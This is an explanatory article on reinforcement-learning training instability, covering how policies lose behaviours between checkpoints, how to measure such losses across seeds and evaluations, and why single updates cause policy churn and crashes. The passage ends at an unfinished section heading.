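# Training-run instability in reinforcement learning: how policies gain a behaviour at one checkpoint and lose it later

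## What does it mean for a policy to lose a behaviour during training?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from numerical rewards for what it does. Training produces a long sequence of slightly different versions of the agent, and a later version can lack a useful behaviour that an earlier one had. Specialists have known this for decades. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) describe agents that repeatedly improve, deteriorate and recover while learning a single task.

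Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from a loading bay to a desk. It receives 50 points on arrival and loses 1 point for every time step. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses the same payoffs in a set of small test environments. The robot's owner wants to keep the carpet between the bay and the desk clean and checks it for wheel marks, but the reward contains no term for them.

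### Policies, returns and runs

A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent chooses its actions. At each time step the network receives the current state *s* (the robot's position, say, or a camera image) and assigns a probability π(*a*|*s*) to each available action *a*. One delivery attempt is an *episode*, and the total reward collected in it is the *return*. A robot that arrives after 14 steps has a return of 50 − 14 = 36. Since chance affects both the robot's choices and what happens in the building, a policy's return is an average over episodes:

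*f*(π) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 1 the formula is the plain average total.

Training changes the network's parameters in small steps called *updates*, and each update produces a new policy. A *training run* is the whole sequence of policies an algorithm produces from one start. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the policy at one point in the run, and the *seed* is the number that fixes the run's random choices. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce a robot that drives round the carpet and another that drives over it, so one run isn't enough to distinguish an algorithm's tendencies from luck.

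Many algorithms also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the return still to come from a given state. The closely related Q function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the return to come after action *a* in state *s*. *Value-based methods* learn Q and then take the best-rated action. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the classic rule, Q-learning, as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + η[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

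where *s*′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions *a*′ available there, and η is the step size. The rule pulls the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next state. The target is therefore partly an estimate too, and errors can feed on themselves.

*Policy-gradient methods* adjust the policy directly to make rewarded actions more likely. The simplest, REINFORCE, moves the parameters in the direction Σ ∇log π(*a*ₜ|*s*ₜ)·*G*ₜ, where *G*ₜ is the return from step *t* onwards. *Actor-critic* methods combine a policy (the actor) with a learned value function (the critic) that rates the policy's actions.

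Algorithms also differ in the data they use. An *on-policy* method learns only from data that the current policy has just produced. An *off-policy* method can also learn from data that earlier or different policies produced. It usually keeps this data in a store called a replay buffer.

Several methods limit how much one update may change the policy, and this change is often measured by the *KL divergence*. For an old policy *p* and a new policy *q* at one state, it equals Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)), which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If the old policy turned left at a junction with probability 0.9 and the new one with probability 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 using natural logarithms.

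Five algorithms come up again and again in work on lost behaviour:

| Algorithm | How it works | Data |
|---|---|---|
| DQN (deep Q-network) | Learns Q with a neural network and takes the best-rated action | Off-policy |
| TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) | Trains an actor with two critics, trusts the lower of their estimates and updates the actor less often | Off-policy |
| SAC (soft actor-critic) | Trains an actor and critics, with a bonus for randomness in the actor's choices | Off-policy |
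| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | Follows the policy gradient but discourages large changes in action probabilities | On-policy |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimization) | Samples several answers to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average; common for language models | On-policy in its basic form |

### Properties and loss events

A policy has lost a behaviour when it fails a test that it used to pass. A *property* is a yes-or-no test of a policy with a threshold, such as "arrives in at least 95% of episodes" or "touches the carpet in under 1% of episodes". A *loss event* is a pair of successive checkpoints from the same run where the policy has the property at the first checkpoint but not at the second.

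The definition has a precedent in image classification. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (2018) defines a forgetting event as a step at which a classifier mislabels an example that it labelled correctly one step before. In continual learning, however, *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) points out that "forgetting" means damage to an old task when a network learns a new one. A loss event doesn't require a second task, since the robot can lose its behaviour on carpet while practising the same delivery throughout.

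The threshold makes the definition precise but a little crude. A robot whose carpet rate rises from 0.9% to 1.1% undergoes a loss event, while one whose rate rises from 1.1% to 60% does not, because it had already failed. It is therefore useful to know the rate as well as whether it crossed the threshold.

Test noise can also make a policy seem to have lost a behaviour it still has. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes variation over time within a run, variation between runs, and variation between episodes of one fixed policy, which is the source of this noise. Suppose the robot's true carpet rate is 0.9%, low enough to have the property, and the owner watches 100 deliveries. A single touch fails the test, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰, or about 60%, so more often than not the owner would record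 a failure in a policy that had not changed.

### Dips, sustained losses and alternation

Patterns of loss differ in whether and how quickly the policy recovers. In the sequences below, P marks a checkpoint that passes and F one that fails. PPPFPPPP contains a *brief dip*, in which the policy regains the property within a few checkpoints. PPPPFFFF shows a *sustained loss*, in which the policy doesn't recover for a long stretch of the run or before it ends. PFPPFFPF is an *alternation*, which consists of repeated loss events with recoveries in between. What counts as "a few" or "long" depends on how often the run saves checkpoints, and widely spaced checkpoints can miss a dip altogether.

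*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) reports both temporary dips and sustained losses in reward. Its agents bid in simulated auctions, five per episode, against a rival that always bids 5. In one configuration of REINFORCE, the reward repeatedly dropped out of the high range and recovered. An actor-critic agent with a learning rate of 10⁻⁸ improved on all three seeds, then fell to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. This second pattern is *policy collapse*, a large and lasting fall in performance after a period of successful learning.

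Repeated gain and loss is easiest to see one question at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, trained language models with GRPO on mathematics problems, saved eight checkpoints per run and marked every benchmark answer right or wrong at each. Many questions switched back and forth between right and wrong, even in models whose overall score had gone up. A forgetting curve that only falls would hide this pattern because, as *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* notes, it cannot represent something forgotten and then relearned. An average also hides it. For example, a robot that serves twenty desks may gain the ability to serve five of them and lose it for two others between checkpoints, and its return will still rise.

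After a dip, more training may restore the behaviour. After a sustained loss, the *last iterate*, the final policy of the run, lacks the behaviour, and only an earlier checkpoint has it. If the behaviour comes and goes repeatedly, whether the last iterate has it depends on when the run stopped.

### How the property relates to the reward

Leike and colleagues gave each of their environments a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. They call an environment a robustness problem if the two are the same and a specification problem if they differ. To understand lost behaviour, it helps to divide specification problems further into those where the reward does not depend on a desired property of the behaviour and those where the agent earns more reward by violating it.

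The reward *supports* arrival. A robot that stops arriving loses its 50 points, so its return falls. The reward then pushes later updates towards restoring arrival, provided the robot still arrives occasionally.

The reward can also be *silent* on a property, meaning that it is the same whether or not the policy has that property. If the routes over the carpet and around it both take 14 steps, both earn 36. The reward then favours neither route, and the return stays the same if the robot stops avoiding the carpet. Leike and colleagues give the example of a robot told to move a box, with an objective that covers only the box and takes no account of a vase in the way. In the experiments of *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the main reward likewise does not depend on patterns of green cells on a grid, and a separate score records how far the agent disturbs them.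 Learning to earn a reward can still affect a property on which the reward is silent. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports that side effects fell by 30–50% early in each run, as agents learned to concentrate on their goals, and that later gains in performance did not reduce them further.

Now suppose the carpet is a shortcut that cuts the trip to 10 steps. Crossing it gives a reward of 40 and driving round it gives 36, so the reward favours breaking the property. One of the gridworlds has this structure. On the short route to the goal, the agent pushes a box into a corner and can never retrieve it, while a longer route leaves the box movable. Each extra step reduces the reward by a point, but only the hidden performance function deducts 10 for the cornered box. When a policy abandons the longer route in such a setting, the learning algorithm is working as intended and the fault lies in the reward,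 so the change shouldn't be called instability.

The total return determines whether the reward supports crossing the carpet, even if the designer never wrote a term for carpet. If the pile slows the wheels so much that crossing takes 18 steps, the same reward supports staying off the carpet.

### Why supervised intuition misleads

In supervised training, a network learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples. A classifier that mislabels a photograph is trained on the same photograph, with the same correct label, on the next pass through the data. It can still forget examples, but this repeated training keeps correcting it. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduces reinforcement learning by starting from supervised training and then removing the fixed dataset.

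A reinforcement-learning policy gathers its own data. Say the two routes are equally long, and an update that improves the robot's cornering also happens to make it slightly more likely to choose the carpet. The next batch of experience contains more carpet crossings and fewer trips down the clean corridor. Later updates improve the crossing further, while the network practises the corridor less and less. Echevarrieta and colleagues describe this as a closed loop, which breaks the assumption, common in proofs of steady improvement, that the data are independent draws from one unchanging source. A replay buffer slows the drift in the data, but most of its contents still come from the agent's own past policies.

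In the auction experiment, a policy that stops making winning bids can also stop learning. A bid below 5 wins nothing and costs nothing, so its return is zero. If every episode in a batch has a return of zero, every *G*ₜ in the REINFORCE formula is zero, and so is the update. One unlucky update can push the policy's bids below 5, and it then needs a winning bid to recover, which it now rarely makes. A classifier that gets everything wrong, by contrast, still receives strong corrections. GRPO can also stop receiving a learning signal. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, lists groups of answers that all fail or all pass as a cause.

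Engineers commonly check a supervised training pipeline by having a model memorise a small dataset, which it does reliably. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried the equivalent in reinforcement learning, using 160 software-repair tasks that the language model Qwen3.5-4B could already solve at least once in four attempts. Training with each of two public recipes raised the reward to roughly 70%, but neither recipe reliably kept it there.

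### Never learned, or learned only for familiar situations

A policy that fails at the end of a run may never have succeeded. Kumar and colleagues therefore label each seed by its training history, with separate codes for early collapse, delayed collapse, sustained high reward, persistently low reward and failure to reach any informative reward. All three seeds of their basic REINFORCE setup with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ failed to reach an informative reward. Their final scores were similar to those of the collapsed actor-critic runs, but these seeds had not lost a learned skill.

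A loss is harder to establish when the policy may have passed the first time by luck. Liu and colleagues' system dropped a task from training as soon as the model solved it in all eight attempts of a group. In any one group, a task with a true success probability of 0.8 has a 17% chance of being dropped, and one with 0.9 has a 43% chance. To check for luck, they retested the same 900 dropped tasks at two later checkpoints, with four attempts per task at each. If the model had passed by luck, its scores should already have been well below 1 at the first of these. The average reward was about 0.95 at step 350, so the model had mastered the tasks, but it fell to about 0.85 at step 500. This is good evidence of a real loss, though a nine-billion-parameter model trained under the same rule showed almost no loss. Part of the decline came from malformed or overlong output rather than lost knowledge.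 On one collection of tasks, attempts cut short for this reason rose from 3 to 28 in 1,200.

Failing in a new situation is also different from losing a behaviour, because the environment changes while the policy stays the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests for this by measuring how well its agents achieve the substitute goal, to rule out incompetence.

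By this standard, a robot that avoids the one carpet it trained with but drives over a new one has not lost a behaviour. The owner would observe a loss if they tested every checkpoint on the same set of unfamiliar carpets, and one checkpoint passed but the next failed.

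## How is the loss measured across seeds and checkpoints, and how common is it?

Researchers measure lost behaviour either by tracking a policy's return through a training run and recording how far it falls, or by testing each checkpoint for a property and counting how many times the policy loses it. Losses are common by both measures in the simulated control tasks that supply most of the data, but the figures depend heavily on how often researchers evaluate the policy and how many episodes they use each time.

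### Drops in the return

Evaluating a policy at regular intervals gives a learning curve *R*₁, *R*₂, *R*₃, … of estimated returns. Chan and colleagues define five measures on such curves, three for variation within a run and two for variation between runs.

To measure variation within a run, researchers usually start by differencing the curve, replacing each return with the change since the previous evaluation, *R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁. Suppose the delivery robot's return rises from 10 to 30 in equal steps of 2. The returns are widely spread although the robot never gets worse, so a measure of spread on the raw curve would penalise the run for learning. The differences all equal 2, so their spread is zero.

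Chan and colleagues also argue that differencing suits the way training curves behave. If a curve is a fixed trend plus noise, a bad evaluation has no effect on the next one and the curve returns to its trend. If each value is the previous value plus a random shock, a drop persists until later shocks happen to offset it, and differencing is the right treatment. They ran a standard test on training runs from Atari games, and it rejected this accumulated-shock model for 72% of the raw curves and 92% of the differenced ones. They conclude that the raw curves are mostly accumulated shocks, though the 72% rejection rate for raw curves weakens that conclusion. The argument from steady learning doesn't depend on this result.

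To measure bad cases they borrow *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) from finance. It is the average of the worst outcomes in a distribution:

CVaR_α(*X*) = E[*X* | *X* ≤ *q*_α]

Here *q*_α is the value below which a fraction α of the outcomes lies. With 200 changes between evaluations and α = 0.05, the CVaR is the average of the ten worst changes.

| Measure | Calculation | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
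| Dispersion across time | Interquartile range of *R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁ within a sliding window | Jitter between evaluations |
| Short-term risk across time | CVaR of *R*ₜ − *R*ₜ₋₁ | Sudden drops |
| Long-term risk across time | CVaR of the drawdown | Large falls from the peak, sudden or slow |
| Dispersion across runs | Interquartile range across seeds at the same point in training, after smoothing each curve | Seeds that learn at different speeds or reach different levels |
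| Risk across runs | CVaR of the final returns across seeds | Seeds that end badly |

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Chan and colleagues prefer it to the standard deviation because returns in training often cluster around two levels, one near the start and one near the end.

*Drawdown* is how far the current return is below the best return so far in the same run. Chan and colleagues write it as a negative number, so that the worst cases lie in the lower tail. Drawdown captures slow declines that the short-term measure misses. If the robot's returns are 36, 34, 32, 30, 28 and 26, no single drop exceeds 2 points, but the drawdown reaches 10.

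Drawdown also depends on how often the researchers evaluate. More evaluations give more chances to record a high peak, and some of those peaks are luck. For a policy that never changes, with normally distributed noise in each evaluation, the expected drawdown is about 1.5 standard deviations after 10 evaluations and 2.5 after 100. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdown only between experiments with the same evaluation frequency. They say a different frequency only makes estimates of their other measures more or less noisy, provided that performance has no cyclical pattern. Alternating policies don't meet that condition. If a robot's return switches between 36 and 26 at successive checkpoints, evaluating every second checkpoint will show a constant return.

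The measures across runs, including risk, do not distinguish a seed that lost a skill from one that never learned it, because both can have a low final return.

Chan and colleagues applied the measures to 30 runs of each of five algorithms on simulated robots, and to five runs of each of four DQN variants on 60 Atari games. Algorithms with similar median returns could differ clearly in reliability, but the results were published as rankings, which do not show how large a typical drop is. The underlying curves also averaged recent training episodes while the policy was still changing, which would have made any short drop look smaller.

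### How far below its best is a typical policy?

Echevarrieta and colleagues give a figure for the typical drop. Their degradation score compares the current policy π*ₜ* with the best policy of the run so far, π*ₜ**:

δ*ₜ* = [*f*(π*ₜ**) − *f*(π*ₜ*)] / [*f*(π*ₜ**) − min{*f*(π*ₜ*), *m*ₜ}]

where *m*ₜ is the mean return of all policies up to that point. The score is 0 if the current policy is the best so far and 1 if it has fallen to the run's mean or below it. For a robot whose best return is 36 and whose mean so far is 20, a current return of 30 gives 6/16, or about 0.38.

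The researchers trained PPO on seven standard control tasks with 30 seeds each, using a common software library and its tuned settings. For each task, they estimated every policy's return from the same 500 start states, so that easier or harder starts could not be mistaken for a change in the policy.

| Task | Median degradation |
|---|---|
| LunarLanderContinuous | 0.02 |
| BipedalWalker | 0.10 |
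| Swimmer | 0.12 |
| Hopper | 0.23 |
| Ant | 0.30 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.32 |
| Walker2d | 0.44 |

On LunarLander, the current policy is usually almost as good as any before it. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the median policy has lost 44% of the gap between the run's best return and its mean return, which is a smaller loss than 44% of the return itself. Echevarrieta and colleagues note that degradation tends to rise with the complexity of the simulation. The pattern is loose, since HalfCheetah and Walker2d have the same numbers of state and action dimensions and Ant has more than either.

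A high score early in a run doesn't necessarily mean that the policy has lost anything useful. The researchers divided each run into initialisation, learning and convergence, and found the biggest differences between tasks during initialisation, when some scores were close to 1. All the policies may be about equally bad at that stage. If so, the score's denominator is small, and a trivial drop can give a high score.

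Echevarrieta and colleagues also compared their curves with curves estimated from the training episodes. The training-episode curves were smoother, often rose almost steadily, and showed some drops late or not at all, partly because each estimate mixes episodes from several successive policies.

### How often does a trained policy crash?

A median is a poor measure of rare, severe drops. Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) measured these drops for TD3 in *For SALE*. They trained it for 5 million steps and used only evaluations from the last million, to exclude the instability of early learning. For about 30% of these evaluations, one or more of the next ten was at least 50% worse.

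One isolated crash counts against all ten evaluations before it, so a figure of 30% doesn't mean that 30% of late policies are bad. With an evaluation every 5,000 steps, the last million steps contain 200 evaluations, and six well-separated crashes among them would be enough to produce that figure. The statistic is most useful to someone who plans to keep training a good policy for another 50,000 steps and wants to know the chance of a severe drop during those steps.

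Published learning curves rarely show such crashes. Fujimoto and colleagues plotted a single TD3 run next to a curve drawn in the usual way, averaged over ten episodes per evaluation, ten seeds and a window of ten evaluations. Each point on the averaged curve combines 100 different policies, which makes the curve look deceptively smooth.

### Counting losses of a property

Return-based measures can't detect when a policy loses a behaviour that doesn't affect its reward, such as keeping off the carpet when both routes are equally long. The owner has to test for that behaviour directly at each checkpoint.

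Consider four seeds with six checkpoints each, where 1 marks a pass and 0 a fail:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share passing | 0% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |

All four seeds pass at some checkpoint, so the algorithm can evidently learn the behaviour, and two pass at the final checkpoint. Of the 11 passes that have a later checkpoint, 4 are followed directly by a fail, a loss rate of 36%. Three of the four seeds lose the behaviour at least once.

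The averaged curve in the bottom row shows only a mild dip between 75% and 50%. It stays flat between checkpoints 2 and 3 because seed C gains the property as seed D loses it.

The measured loss rate also depends on the number of checkpoints. If the owner had saved only checkpoints 1, 3 and 5, the table would show only one loss, in seed B. Seed C would appear to have learned the property once and kept it. A report of a loss rate should therefore state how much training lies between checkpoints.

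For a limit on speed or damage, the size of the violation matters too. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark for methods that maximise reward while keeping a separate cost under a limit *d*, integrate the excess over training:

cumulative violation = (1 / [*d*(*T*₁ − *T*₀)]) ∫ max(*C*(*t*) − *d*, 0) d*t*

*C*(*t*) is the policy's cost per episode after *t* steps of training, between *T*₀ and *T*₁. A value of 0.5 on the measure means that the policy exceeded the cost limit by an average of 50%. In a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, three of the four methods compared broke the cost limit during training, but all four ended within it, so a table of final scores would show no violations. The measure does not distinguish a policy that lost safe behaviour from one that had not yet learned it, so it can supplement the count of loss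 events but not replace it.

### False alarms

So far, we have taken every pass and fail in the table as correct, but test noise can make an unchanged policy seem to lose a property.

Suppose a policy's true success rate stays at 90%, and it passes an evaluation if it succeeds in at least 18 of 20 episodes. It has a 68% chance of passing each evaluation, so the chance that it passes one evaluation and fails the next is 0.68 × 0.32, or 22%. Over six evaluations, the chance of at least one such apparent loss is 82%.

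On average, a fail would follow 32% of this policy's passes, close to the 36% in the table of four seeds. If each entry in that table came from 20 episodes, the four losses would be weak evidence that any policy had changed.

In *Let's Play Again* (2019), Clary, Foley and colleagues trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then recorded 100 games from every trained policy. Some policies' scores varied widely from game to game. For one algorithm on Q\*bert, the scores formed two peaks, and the mean of about 2,425 was among the least common results. Clary and colleagues warn that a researcher who plays only a few games per seed may mistake variation within each policy for differences between seeds. The same mistake is possible when comparing two checkpoints of one run.

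Repeated tests of the same checkpoint can also give different scores on physical robots. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) found this with a low-cost robot arm that had learned from human demonstrations.

### Reducing false alarms

Using more episodes greatly reduces false alarms for policies that are clearly above the threshold. A policy with a true success rate of 95% appears to lose the property between two 20-episode evaluations about 7% of the time. With 200 episodes and a requirement of 180 successes, the figure falls to about 0.1%. More episodes do not help a policy whose true rate is exactly 90%, because the problem there is having one sharp threshold. Such a policy passes the longer test slightly more than half the time, and its false-alarm rate rises from 22% to about 25%.

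The owner can instead set separate thresholds for gain and loss. For example, a policy gains the property with at least 18 successes out of 20 and loses it only if it later scores 14 or fewer. For the unchanging 90% policy, the chance that the next evaluation records a loss falls from 32% to about 1%. However, moderate declines become harder to detect. If the true success rate drops to 80%, each evaluation has only a 20% chance of detecting the decline.

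A confirmation test partly avoids this problem. When a checkpoint fails, the owner runs another 20 episodes on the same saved policy and records a loss only if it fails again. For the unchanging 90% policy, the chance of recording a false loss after a pass then falls from 22% to 7%. A longer confirmation test works even better for policies away from the threshold, and it is practical because the owner runs it only after a failure.

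Starting both checkpoints from the same states also helps. Say an old checkpoint succeeds from 180 of 200 starts and a new one from 170. If the two sets of starts are unrelated and neither policy is better, a difference at least this large arises by chance about 13% of the time. If the starts are shared, the results might show that the new policy fails from 14 starts where the old one succeeded and succeeds from 4 where the old one failed. A split at least this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if neither policy were better. Pairing helps more when the start state has more influence on whether the episode succeeds. Echevarrieta and colleagues point out that the library they used draws new start states for each evaluation by default, so researchers have to set it to keep them the same.

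The number of episodes needed to rank a run's policies reliably varies by task. Echevarrieta and colleagues ranked all the policies of each run by their return from 500 starts, then again using smaller, separate sets. They looked for the smallest set whose mean rank correlation with the original ranking was still above 0.95 after subtracting one standard deviation. Hopper needed 5 episodes and LunarLander needed 250. LunarLander has the lowest degradation of the seven tasks, so many of its policies are probably almost equally good, and small errors in measuring their return can reorder them.

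### Checking a property without sampling

For small networks, researchers can avoid sampling noise by using a formal verification tool, which searches all permitted inputs and either returns one that violates a given property or proves that none exists. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) also describes tools that list the unsafe regions of the state space, which would show how much of a property a policy had lost.

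Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, used this approach to count lost properties directly. They trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target using seven distance sensors. The robot could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. One property was that no sensor reading could make it turn left twelve times in a row, because that would return it to its original position and leave it circling forever. Another was the same for right turns.

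The study used 52 seeds for each of three algorithms and kept five checkpoints per seed, all with a success rate of at least 96%. It classed a seed's checkpoints as unstable for a property if one checkpoint had the property and a later one lacked it. Across the two properties, there were 21 such cases for DDQN (a variant of DQN), 10 for REINFORCE and 1 for PPO. In every case the robot still almost always reached its target, so the success rate did not reveal the loss.

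These counts are probably too low, and by different amounts for each algorithm. The verification tool had a limit of 12 hours per query, and many queries about circling ran out of time. It answered 87% of the circling queries for PPO, 78% for REINFORCE and only 48% for DDQN, calculated from the published totals. A loss can be counted only if the tool gives a definite answer at both checkpoints, so DDQN may have had many more losses than the study could count.

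Verification also applies a much stricter standard than testing over episodes. A single bad sensor reading is enough to fail a policy, even if the robot would almost never encounter it. But a less thorough search can make a policy look safer than it is. A faster search for collisions by Amir and colleagues, which followed the network's gradients, found 1,421 of the 2,126 violations that the verification tool had found.

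### How many seeds are enough?

Running more evaluation episodes improves the estimate of one policy's performance, but estimating how the algorithm typically performs requires training with more seeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods on eight tasks with 20 seeds each and measured how the 95% confidence interval of the final score narrowed as they added seeds. Half the width of the interval was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. With ten seeds it was about 5% on the easiest tasks and 30% on the hardest, where an agent occasionally failed to learn anything useful.

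Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. On two of the eight tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher with only those three runs would have had no sign that the interval was too narrow.

The CRAX figures are for average final scores, and five seeds may well be enough to estimate those on an easy task. Detecting rare losses takes many more. If none of 5 seeds loses a property, the true share of runs that lose it could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. With no losses in 10 seeds the upper limit is 26%, and with none in 30 it is about 10%. In the table of four seeds, two pass at the end, which is compatible with a true share of passing runs from 7% to 93%.

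Saving more checkpoints does not make up for having few seeds. The 11 passes in that table are not independent, since seed D alone accounts for two of the four losses. Chan and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole runs when they calculate confidence intervals. Applying the same procedure to a loss rate means drawing four seeds at random from the four, allowing repeats, recalculating the rate, and doing this many times. The rate is zero if every seed drawn is A, and two-thirds if every seed drawn is D.

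## How can a single update undo a good policy?

A single update usually changes a policy's actions in many states. Most of these changes have little effect on the return, but in tasks such as walking, a slightly different action can lead to a fall, so one update can cut the return by more than half.

### One update changes many decisions

A value-based agent takes the action it rates highest, so its decision in a state changes whenever an update moves a different action to the top. Suppose the delivery robot rates turning left at a junction at 20.1 and turning right at 20.0. An update on data from a different corridor happens to raise the first rating by 0.2 and the second by 0.4, and the robot now turns right. *Policy churn* is the share of states in which the preferred action changes. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measure the change from a policy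 π to a policy π′ in state *s* as

*W*(π, π′|*s*) = ½ Σ |π(*a*|*s*) − π′(*a*|*s*)|

If both policies always take their best-rated action, *W* is 1 in states where the preferred action has changed and 0 elsewhere. The average of *W* over all states is then the churn.

DQN and related agents keep an older copy of their network, the target network, to calculate learning targets. Schaul and colleagues compared the two networks on states from the replay buffer when the copy was exactly one update behind. Across 15 Atari games, one update changed the preferred action in about 9% of states for DoubleDQN, a DQN variant. For R2D2, a related agent with a memory and much larger batches, the figure was about 6%. Late in training on Pong, when performance had stopped changing, it was still about 5%.

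Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, but the true figure is about one. At that rate, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times over the ten million updates of a full DQN run.

One update can affect so many states because they all share the network's parameters. Let δ be the error that the update corrects for action *a* in state *s*, which is the bracketed term in the Q-learning rule. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, approximate the resulting change for some other state *s̄* and action *ā* as

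Δ*Q*(*s̄*, *ā*) ≈ η δ ∇*Q*(*s̄*, *ā*) · ∇*Q*(*s*, *a*)

The two gradients measure how each estimate depends on the parameters. If the agent kept its estimates in a table, with one entry per state and action, no two estimates would share a parameter and the product of their gradients would be zero. A neural network uses the same parameters for many estimates, so the product is rarely zero.

### Which conditions produce churn?

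A reinforcement-learning agent's data change as its policy changes. To test whether this explains churn, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames on five games, then froze a copy of the policy and let only that copy generate data. The learner's churn stayed high even though it now trained on a stable stream of experience.

The learning targets were still changing, however, because Q-learning calculates them partly from the network's own estimates. The researchers replaced them with the returns the frozen policy actually obtained. This turned the task into ordinary regression with noisy labels, but churn remained at a similar level.

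Restricting which layers could train had a much larger effect. When the researchers froze every layer except the last, the estimates became a linear function of fixed features, and most of the churn disappeared. Churn rose again as they let more layers train, with the biggest jump between one trainable layer and several.

Churn also depends on the *action gap*, the difference between the two highest ratings in a state. A small error can change which action is rated highest only if the gap is narrow. Advantage Learning, a variant of Q-learning that lowers the ratings of inferior actions, widened the gaps and reduced churn substantially. Switching between interchangeable actions explains little of the churn. When R2D2 had three copies of every action, its switches did not concentrate among the copies.

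Schaul and colleagues conclude that churn needs both a network in which each update can affect every state and a noisy learning process, such as one with small batches or a high learning rate. Greedy action choice can also make a policy cycle between alternatives, but they think this is probably not the main cause because larger networks, which can represent the values more accurately, tended to churn more.

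Churn also occurs in methods that train a policy directly, and Tang and Berseth measured it in PPO, TD3 and SAC. In an actor-critic method, an unintended change in the critic alters the direction in which the actor learns, while an unintended change in the actor alters the critic's targets, because these depend on the action the actor would take next. Tang and Berseth argue that such errors can build up over many updates.

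PPO's limit on policy change offers only partial protection because it covers only the states in the current batch. An update can still change the action probabilities in other states, including those from earlier batches, by more than the limit.

### How much can the return change after one update?

Churn counts changed decisions, whatever their effect on the return. Rahn, D’Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured that effect directly. They write *R*(θ) for the return of a policy with parameters θ and define its *post-update return* as

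ℛ(θ) = *R*(*u*(θ, *X*))

where *u* performs one update and *X* is the random batch of data for that update. Different batches lead to different new policies, so ℛ(θ) has a probability distribution, the *post-update return distribution*.

Rahn and colleagues saved ten checkpoints from each of 20 seeds for PPO, TD3 and SAC, for a total of 600 policies per task. They made 1,000 separate updates to each policy, always starting from the same saved parameters, and ran every resulting policy for up to 1,000 time steps. Because the simulator and the policies' actions were deterministic and the start state was fixed, a low return had to come from the update and not from test noise.

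The researchers measure how often updates turn out badly using the *left-tail probability*, the chance that an updated policy earns less than half of the distribution's most common return. If 970 of the delivery robot's 1,000 updated versions earn about 36 and the other 30 earn less than 18, the left-tail probability is 3%. Among the trained policies, it ranged from zero to roughly 10%.

Even a few per cent chance of a crash at each evaluation is enough to produce frequent crashes over a long run. Fujimoto and colleagues found that TD3 had a 30% chance of a severe drop within ten evaluations. If crashes were independent, a 3.5% chance at each evaluation would be enough to produce that result.

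Policies with similar returns can respond very differently to an update. Rahn and colleagues compared two SAC policies for the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using 10,000 updates of each. One policy hopped with a curved, unstable gait that was sometimes faster, but its returns after an update had a thick left tail, meaning that some updates caused large drops. The other stayed upright and could be slower, but its returns after an update clustered closely around their mean. Comparing returns alone would give little reason to choose the upright policy.

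The low returns came from sudden mistakes. Rahn and colleagues compared pairs of policies, one successful and one failing, that were each one update away from the same TD3 policy. The two usually collected reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a mistake. In the walking task, the mistake ended the episode. In HalfCheetah, where episodes don't end early, the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered.

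A run that crashes may still be close to good policies. When the researchers blended the parameters of two policies from the same run, the return rarely collapsed anywhere between them, even when the two were at least 100,000 training steps apart. Blends of policies from different runs collapsed much more often. An update that causes a fall may therefore have moved the policy into a small region of bad policies surrounded by good ones, and a later update may restore the behaviour. This would fit the brief dips in many learning curves.

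Most of these experiments used simulated robots. In a smaller test with PPO on four Atari games, returns also varied widely after one update, but their distributions often had different shapes, so the left-tail probability described them less well.

### Why small changes can have large effects

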